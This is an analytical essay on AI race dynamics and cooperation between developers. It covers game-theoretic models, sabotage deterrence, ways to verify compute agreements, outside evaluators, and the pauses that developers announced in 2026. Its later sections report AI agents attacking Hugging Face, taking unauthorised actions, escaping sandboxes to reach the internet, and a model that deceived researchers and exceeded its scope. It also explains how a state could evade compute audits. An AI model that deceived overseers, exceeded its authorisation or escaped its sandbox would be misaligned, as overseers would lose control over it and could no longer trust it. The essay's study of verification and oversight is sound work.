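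Neither model includes an agreement, so neither shows that inspections are harmful. In the worked game, knowing that a rival has complied helps sustain an agreement, but a developer that learns its rival is only a month behind might be tempted to break one. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting whether a developer has complied without publishing how capable its models are. OpenAI's published perplexity figures do the reverse, since they reveal its progress but not its precautions.

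### Five factors that favour cooperation

The conditions for cooperation fit into one inequality, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used to identify five factors. The three authors, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, wrote about companies, but the reasoning also applies to states. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is rational when

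p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The table explains the letters and shows what they are worth in the worked game when D is 50.

| Factor | What it means | Worked game at D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably cooperate (high p) | Any p from 0 to 1 |
| Shared upside | Cooperation by both pays well (high a) | 45 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little (high b) | −5 |
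| Low advantage | Cheating a cooperative rival gains little (low c) | 55 |
| Shared downside | A race between both pays badly (low d) | 10 |

Trust isn't enough in this example, because a company does better by racing whether its rival is careful (55 rather than 45) or races too (10 rather than −5). The payoffs have to change. With a fine of more than 10 for racing, a company would do better to be careful if its rival is careful, and the companies would be in an assurance game. With a fine of more than 15, it would do better to be careful whatever its rival does. Governments can impose such fines on their own companies, which is a strong point in favour of national law, but there is usually nobody to collect fines between states.

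Askell and her co-authors noted that liability and customers can have similar effects. If customers pay more for safe systems, a company loses less by being careful when its rivals are not. Trust also tends to build on itself, because a company that shows trust gives others a reason to return it, but distrust spreads the same way. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, so a game with a single decision probably overstates the difficulty of cooperating.

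Their analysis assumed that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledged might not be true of AI. They also noted that companies can cooperate to different degrees, that one may fall short unintentionally, and that an unclear agreement makes it hard to say who has broken it. An accidental breach could set off the same retaliation as a deliberate one. Under the detection rule in the worked game, a false accusation would cause two honest developers to start racing.

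In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) considered a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard promises not to develop one type of technology. In their model, such a deal can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something it values by breaking it. Plan A similarly offers other countries access to AI in return for joining. But the leader has to keep sharing, and the discoveries it shares must not help the laggard build the technology it has given up.

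### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to make such an attempt.

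The threat of sabotage changes the worked game in much the same way as detection does. Suppose that D is 0 and that sabotage succeeds with probability k, leaving a racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 67.5(1 − k), which is less than 47.5 when k is above about 30%. Sabotage can deter racing with a lower success rate than detection needs, because a sabotaged racer gets nothing, while a detected racer is still in an even race.

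The main criticism of the plan is that a state may not be able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, or to stop it in time. A training run is much harder to recognise from outside than a missile launch, and the rival may have copied the finished model to other sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a reply by David Abecassis of MIRI about what would have to change before the plan met the conditions for deterrence.

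Sabotaging careful states by mistake would also weaken the threat, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has less reason to be careful. If a careful state has a 20% chance of being sabotaged anyway and ending up with nothing, being careful is worth only 38, and deterring a racer requires sabotage to succeed about 44% of the time instead of 30%. The attacks could also start a war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Davidson's objection to Plan A's threats applies here too, since a state that fears retaliation may decide not to attack.

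Sabotage therefore doesn't remove the need for verification. States would have to watch one another closely and agree, at least roughly, on what would provoke an attack.

### What the models cannot show

All these results depend on how bad the players think a disaster would be. Nobody can measure D, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened. The players may also disagree about it. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the same risks and benefits, which they listed as a limitation of their model.

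A disagreement about D can ruin an agreement that one side sincerely wants. Suppose American leaders estimate D at 120 and Chinese leaders estimate it at 50. The Chinese leaders will race whatever the Americans do. The Americans would be careful if the Chinese were, but if they know the Chinese estimate, they race too, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the Americans instead estimate D at 200, they stay careful even though the Chinese race, and the risk is still 25%.

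The chance of a disaster matters as much as its severity and is no easier to measure. In the worked game, if a lone racer's chance of causing a disaster is 10% instead of 25%, racing against a careful rival is the better choice until D reaches 670. Two governments could agree on how bad a disaster would be and still make opposite choices because one trusts its engineers more to prevent it.

The D that is right for a country might be wrong for its leaders. Roussel and his co-authors noted that a party facing an election every four years may sacrifice the country's long-term interest. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that, for an individual, superintelligence might mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Somebody who believes that may accept a risk that would be irrational for the state. The post's author thought government leaders don't consider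 this when they make decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

The models also don't give a single prediction when D is between 100 and 150, because caution and racing are both stable there. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, so credible evidence about the danger could matter a great deal. An incident that convinced both governments that D was 140 rather than 50 would make an agreement far easier to keep, even if the technology stayed the same. But a government that would gain from slowing its rival has a reason to exaggerate D, so the rival may not believe its warnings.

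## Whether cheating could be detected in time

In the worked game, even developers with no fear of disaster will keep an agreement if a cheat has at least a 53% chance of being caught early enough for its rival to respond. The time available to catch a cheat depends on how long its project takes. Inspectors with a 7% chance of finding a hidden project in any year have about a 50% chance of finding it within ten years, but a 20% chance of finding it within three.

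*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two tasks. The first is to check that a state has described its declared computing accurately and that the resulting models pass any tests the agreement requires. The second is to check that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The RAND working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so inspectors could leave smaller users alone.

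Both jobs start with the chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Training on that scale is hard to hide.

### Where the chips go

New chips are the easiest to track, because only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. Inspectors could count them at the factory and check that they reach licensed data centres, which takes records and access more than new technology. A state could still smuggle some chips out in transit. Buying ordinary consumer chips instead would help it much less, because delays and limited memory make hundreds of small chips far less useful together than their total computing power suggests, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

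Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The AI Futures Project estimated that governments could trace 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which need entire power plants to run. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Scher and colleagues also propose compulsory reporting, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody has attempted such a search, so the 98.5% figure is a forecast. Chips that a front company bought and resold might be especially hard to trace.

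Researchers already look for large data centers. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* combines satellite images with permits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to monitor future agreements. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI may miss sites that use less than 100 megawatts and can't always tell who is using a site or how much.

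A dangerous site could be smaller than that. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 30,000 of them use 42 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have secret sources as well as satellites, so they would probably miss less than Epoch AI does.

### What a hidden 1.5% could do

If a country had two million chips, a round number chosen for illustration, 30,000 would be 1.5% of its stock. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's limits, those 30,000 chips would together perform 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

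| Training run | Time on 30,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's upper limit | 19 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as for DeepSeek-R1 | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, about the scale of today's leading models | 2 years |

The hidden site could break MIRI's limit in a day, but the resulting model would be no better than those everyone is still allowed to use. To win, the cheater would have to get far ahead. The AI Futures Project calculated that if a state used its hidden 1.5% to develop the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than ten years to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage.

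Better algorithms could shorten that time. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after three years the two-year run in the table would take about a month, or the state could spend the full two years and use only about 1,100 chips. Those chips would need 1.6 megawatts, which a large office building might use, so a search for power plants would not find them. MIRI's treaty restricts research for this reason, and a hidden team that cannot read other people's results has to find the improvements itself.

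Some critics expect bigger surprises. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement predicted that analogue hardware could eventually run today's best models on about 20 watts, which would make it nearly pointless to track chips. The prediction depends on whether engineers can scale up laboratory examples. Another critic, in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, asked what would happen if a covert project rushed to develop an AI design that works more like a brain. The reply was that sudden improvements have rarely come from much less than frontier levels of computing, and that there is no obvious reason to expect more of them under Plan A. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so governments should not treat ten years as a safe minimum.

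Plan A estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and concludes that such a project would not be worth trying. A reader objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China could benefit from signing even if the project it kept going in secret failed.

China would also slow America by signing and keeping its word, however, so this benefit is a reason to sign and not a reason to cheat. Let V be what a successful covert project is worth to China, B what an American slowdown is worth, and d the chance that inspectors find the project and the slowdown ends. With a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only when

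0.1V > dB.

If V is 100 and B is 20, China gains from cheating only if d is below 50%. If B is 40, it gains only if d is below 25%. The more China values the slowdown, the more it risks by cheating. This reply assumes that inspectors find the project early. If they take eight years, China will already have benefited from most of the slowdown, and the reader's objection is much stronger.

### What the chips compute

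Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, three of which rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do | A supplier may have tampered with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
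| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate the total computing, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work | Inspectors need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | The cheat may employ only loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
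| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The third layer works like an audit. A company declares a training run and keeps records of it. Inspectors pick a few parts of the run, repeat them on trusted computers and see whether the results match. They then add up the declared work and compare it with the total amount of computing estimated from power meters. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that total, the other 20% needs an explanation.

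A cheat could design code and data to pass the repeated parts while hiding something else, or it could pretend to be inefficient. Suppose a company says it gets 30% of its chips' theoretical maximum output but actually gets 40%. It can finish the declared work in three-quarters of the declared time and use the rest for a secret project. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficient the work could be, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

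They expected that cheaters could get around the three equipment layers until researchers make substantial progress. The equipment designs are still at an early stage. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes equipment for existing data centres, is a working draft that invites experts to point out its mistakes. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology.

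Several weak layers of detection can be strong together. If each layer had a 12% chance of catching a cheat, independently of the others, all six together would reach the 53% in the worked game. If only the three that rely on people were available, they would each need a 22% chance. But those three are not very independent, because a small and loyal team would make informers rarer, interviews less useful and spying harder.

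In November 2026 Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a tool that checks a narrower claim. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. A company first publishes a commitment, a sort of digital seal on the model, and each proof then shows that the reply came from that model.

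The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs is far more demanding, with an overhead of about 72 times per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

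Inspectors could limit the added overhead to about 7% by asking for proofs of only one reply in a thousand. If they chose the replies at random, 300 checks would give them a 95% chance of catching a company that used a different model for 1% of its replies. But FlashProve only covers replies, so it can't show that the company isn't training something else on other chips. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code match exactly.

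### Inspections that reveal too much

Better tools for detecting cheating would not necessarily lead to an agreement. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to be close enough to catch cheating, but what inspectors learn may help the other side in a war. Inspectors who count a country's missiles, for instance, may also learn where they are kept. If any inspection that could detect cheating would also weaken the inspected state too much, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer not to.

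The worked game can illustrate the trade-off, with invented figures for three kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm from leaked secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 20% | 0 |
| Counting chips and metering power | 45% | 2 |
| Reading research code | 80% | 20 |

When D, the loss from a disaster, is 0, each developer gets 47.5 if both are careful and 30 if both race, so an agreement is worth 17.5 to each. The agreement needs a 53% chance of detecting cheating. Only reading the code gives that chance, but the harm from leaked secrets exceeds what the agreement is worth, so the developers don't make one. When D is 25, a 36% chance of detection is enough. Counting chips and metering power can provide that, and doing so reduces the agreement's value by only 2. Fear of disaster therefore makes an agreement easier to verify as well as more attractive, because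 less intrusive inspections are enough.

The most damaging AI secrets to lose are research ideas and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A rival that steals the weights has the finished model without paying to train it. Engineers can at least try to keep weights hidden from inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special hardware in each side's data centres and a jointly verified data centre that would analyse confidential material without exposing it. FlashProve's proofs are also designed to reveal nothing beyond the claim they prove.

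Companies have begun to test similar arrangements on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator tested a Google model with questions that Google could not see, so Google could not train the model to answer them.

Research ideas are harder to protect, because an inspector who understands a new training method can remember it. A treaty that limits only chips can mostly avoid this problem, but limits on research and rules that depend on how fast a company's models are improving can't.

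### What outsiders could ask the companies

American companies face the same trade-off when they let outsiders check their safety work. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about the risk of losing control of their systems. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, described its limits in Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to work out its argument about risk in advance and then ask only questions that were obviously connected to it. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask for a detailed description of their training process, even though such a description might have revealed dangers that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked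 doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When others saw what remained after the redactions, they raised many new points. In METR's first exercise inside a company, only one employee knew what was happening, and he spent three weeks hiding it from his manager.

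Each company largely controlled what METR could learn and what the public could read, so the report could miss a danger that a company had overlooked or preferred not to mention. These limits do not show that any company lied.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to see much more. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for embedding them. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

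Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its employees. The comparison is helpful but flatters the AI companies, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't choose a friendlier one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

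In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work.

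Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to conclude and publish, but that it may approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty seems to have published no findings by early December.

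Two reports by other evaluators have appeared since Amodei made his promise, both from work that began before it. The first, in October, covered a pilot in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its deployed safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public got a summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it.

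This is good evidence that people on the inside can find problems that a company has missed. But OpenAI wanted these problems found because it was trying to improve the system. A company breaking an agreement would have a strong reason to keep evaluators away from the evidence.

The second report came from a larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. This time METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

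Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to companies here, because the evidence that would show outsiders how fast a company is advancing would also help its rivals advance.

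METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

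The episode also shows how hard it would be to enforce a speed limit. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had set the limit at twice the earlier rate, even evaluators with this much access could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken it. A required 90-day wait before using a new model for research would be much easier to check, because evaluators would only need to establish when the work began.

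Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken whistleblowers and interviews, two of the three existing layers.

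### Opening all the research

Cotra would like to replace this system with the total research transparency that Plan A proposes. Anyone could see whatever a company's own researchers see, including its training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

Evaluators would no longer have to guess in advance which facts might matter or wait months to discuss them. Rules could also be simpler. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, because the model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It is hard to write an exact rule about how much pressure is too much, but if rival companies' researchers could watch the training, they could object as soon as they saw a violation of the rule's spirit. They have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to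 complain. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies use.

Cotra acknowledged that under total transparency, the companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore still applies. The leader would have to accept the loss, which a government might do if it feared the race more than it valued its lead. Cotra expects that people will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop, though she warned that this would make it harder to know whether to trust the resulting AI.

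## What developers have given up for safety so far

No agreement yet requires developers to slow down, so the companies that have done so had no assurance that their rivals would too. Several held something back in 2026, usually for days or weeks. This is the best evidence so far of how much competitiveness a developer will give up for safety without a commitment from its rivals.

### Promises with a way out

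In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

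Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead, and only until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Both exceptions have a reasonable justification. Once a reckless rival has released a dangerous system, a careful company that holds back a similar one becomes less competitive and may prevent little harm. But these promises are weakest when competition is closest and developers are most tempted to cut corners on safety. If several companies adopted OpenAI's exception, one reckless release could lead them all to relax their rules in turn. The duty to announce any change would at least give others a chance to object.

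On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called on the world's major AI developers to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of the company, says Anthropic's own pledge at the time applied only if every rival did the same. The critic thought Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

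### Pauses and delays in 2026

What the companies actually did was less conditional than these policies.

| When | What the developer gave up | How long | What prompted it | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | 4 months | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public | They probably closed part of the gap |
| August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some training too |
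| August | Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised actions during tests | OpenAI paused some training too |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Until a successor came out on 17 November | The model exceeded its instructions in tests | Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models |
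| November to January | Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models | At least 6 weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | OpenAI and Google released new models |

The longest delay, in the first row, was Anthropic's holding back of Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

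In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's measures that month went beyond training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

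OpenAI used its September pause in training to fix security flaws. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet", according to an OpenAI post quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and started training again.

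OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to assess. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven extra weeks for an upgrade. Safety may not have been the only reason for the cancellation, because businesses don't want to pay for an agent that ignores its instructions.

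OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The cost of the delay is unclear, since OpenAI has kept raising money from private investors at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to at least January. Separately, it has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Some reports treated these two delays as one. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these "costly delays" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest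 frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic also gave up some of its best researchers' time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior. It still released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for pacing, and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

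### How much time the delays bought

Amodei considers six weeks a long delay, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it will gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

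Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to rivals, but the delay may give the world very little extra time to prepare if the company's researchers keep learning at nearly the same pace. How the developer uses the delay may matter more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the six weeks partly to protect its next model's weights from theft, and that it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

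The company's new waiting period might slow progress more. Once Anthropic has trained a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help develop better ones, according to Constantin. Safety and security work is exempt. By the earlier calculation, while each model takes 120 days to build, the wait only reduces the number of generations a developer can build in a year from 3 to 2.7. If AI cuts the building time to 14 days, the same wait halves the number, from 26 to 13.

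Lifland modelled what these waits would do if developers kept to them while AI took over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

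Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. One would expect this gap from a company that will accept a short delay alone but wants its rivals to share a longer one. The gap doesn't show exactly how long a delay Anthropic would accept alone, though, because Amodei calls the current wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### Whether rivals held back too

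Google is the clearest counterexample. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay, but Google then released its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei wants the law to slow self-improvement, but the day before he published his second essay, Google DeepMind credited it for Gemini's leap in performance, according to Constantin.

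Hassabis's endorsement has had no visible effect on the timing of Google's releases. The releases don't show that Google was careless, since it may have tested the models thoroughly and had probably begun training them before September. Johnson lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from internal testing environments over the summer, but no pause at Google like OpenAI's or Anthropic's seems to have become public.

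Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. These positions are consistent if the company thinks the danger comes from particular models that their developers can recognise and hold back. Delaying individual models does not help if the danger comes from the speed of the whole field.

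Musk also agreed with Amodei, though he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But SpaceXAI does not seem to have announced any delay since then.

OpenAI matched one of Anthropic's commitments when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, but this sets a developer back much less than slowing its research would. By early December, no rival seems to have announced a pretraining delay or a waiting period in response to Anthropic's. The two companies that paused in August each did so after incidents of its own, rather than as part of a joint slowdown.

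Neither company visibly waited for the other. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, though it may not have known about the pause, which OpenAI disclosed a few days later. OpenAI had more warning when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, because Anthropic had mentioned its pretraining delay in its listing documents three weeks earlier, on 26 October. OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model at multistep professional work, for a fraction of the cost.

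Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already named the problem in early September. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. If companies announced their pauses in advance, with dates and conditions, rivals would at least be able to respond in kind. (They could also time a release to take advantage.)

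### Why the companies held back

Most of the training pauses followed incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in August after their agents had taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI paused again in September after a model reached the internet. These pauses were partly self-protection, because a company whose agents attack other businesses can expect investigations and lawsuits. Such pauses also tend to end once engineers have fixed the immediate fault. We can't infer from them whether a company would pause for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

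Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test of that. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours, in the days before his announcement, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed them as exaggerated. Unless better evidence for them appears, the delay looks like a real case of a developer giving up time as a precaution.

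Critics suspect a financial motive. Amodei published the essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and they rose by about 7% when the market opened. The June appeal for a slowdown came days after the company reportedly filed confidential listing papers. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, but admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. The price rise is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day to match its addition to MSCI's global indexes.

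The same critic gives good reason to think that Anthropic did not invent the delay for publicity. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights. It listed the delay among the risks of buying the shares, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Anthropic may well have chosen a convenient moment to publicise the delay more widely.

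Reputation probably matters to both companies. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was under pressure from people it had once considered allies. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Delaying a model to protect a company's reputation still counts as a delay, but the company has less reason to do it once the public stops paying attention.

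OpenAI also had a practical reason to consider slowing down. In September, when Altman raised with his staff the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reports. A pause in training might have freed some chips for paying customers. There is no evidence that the shortage led to the pause that followed, but it would have reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing.

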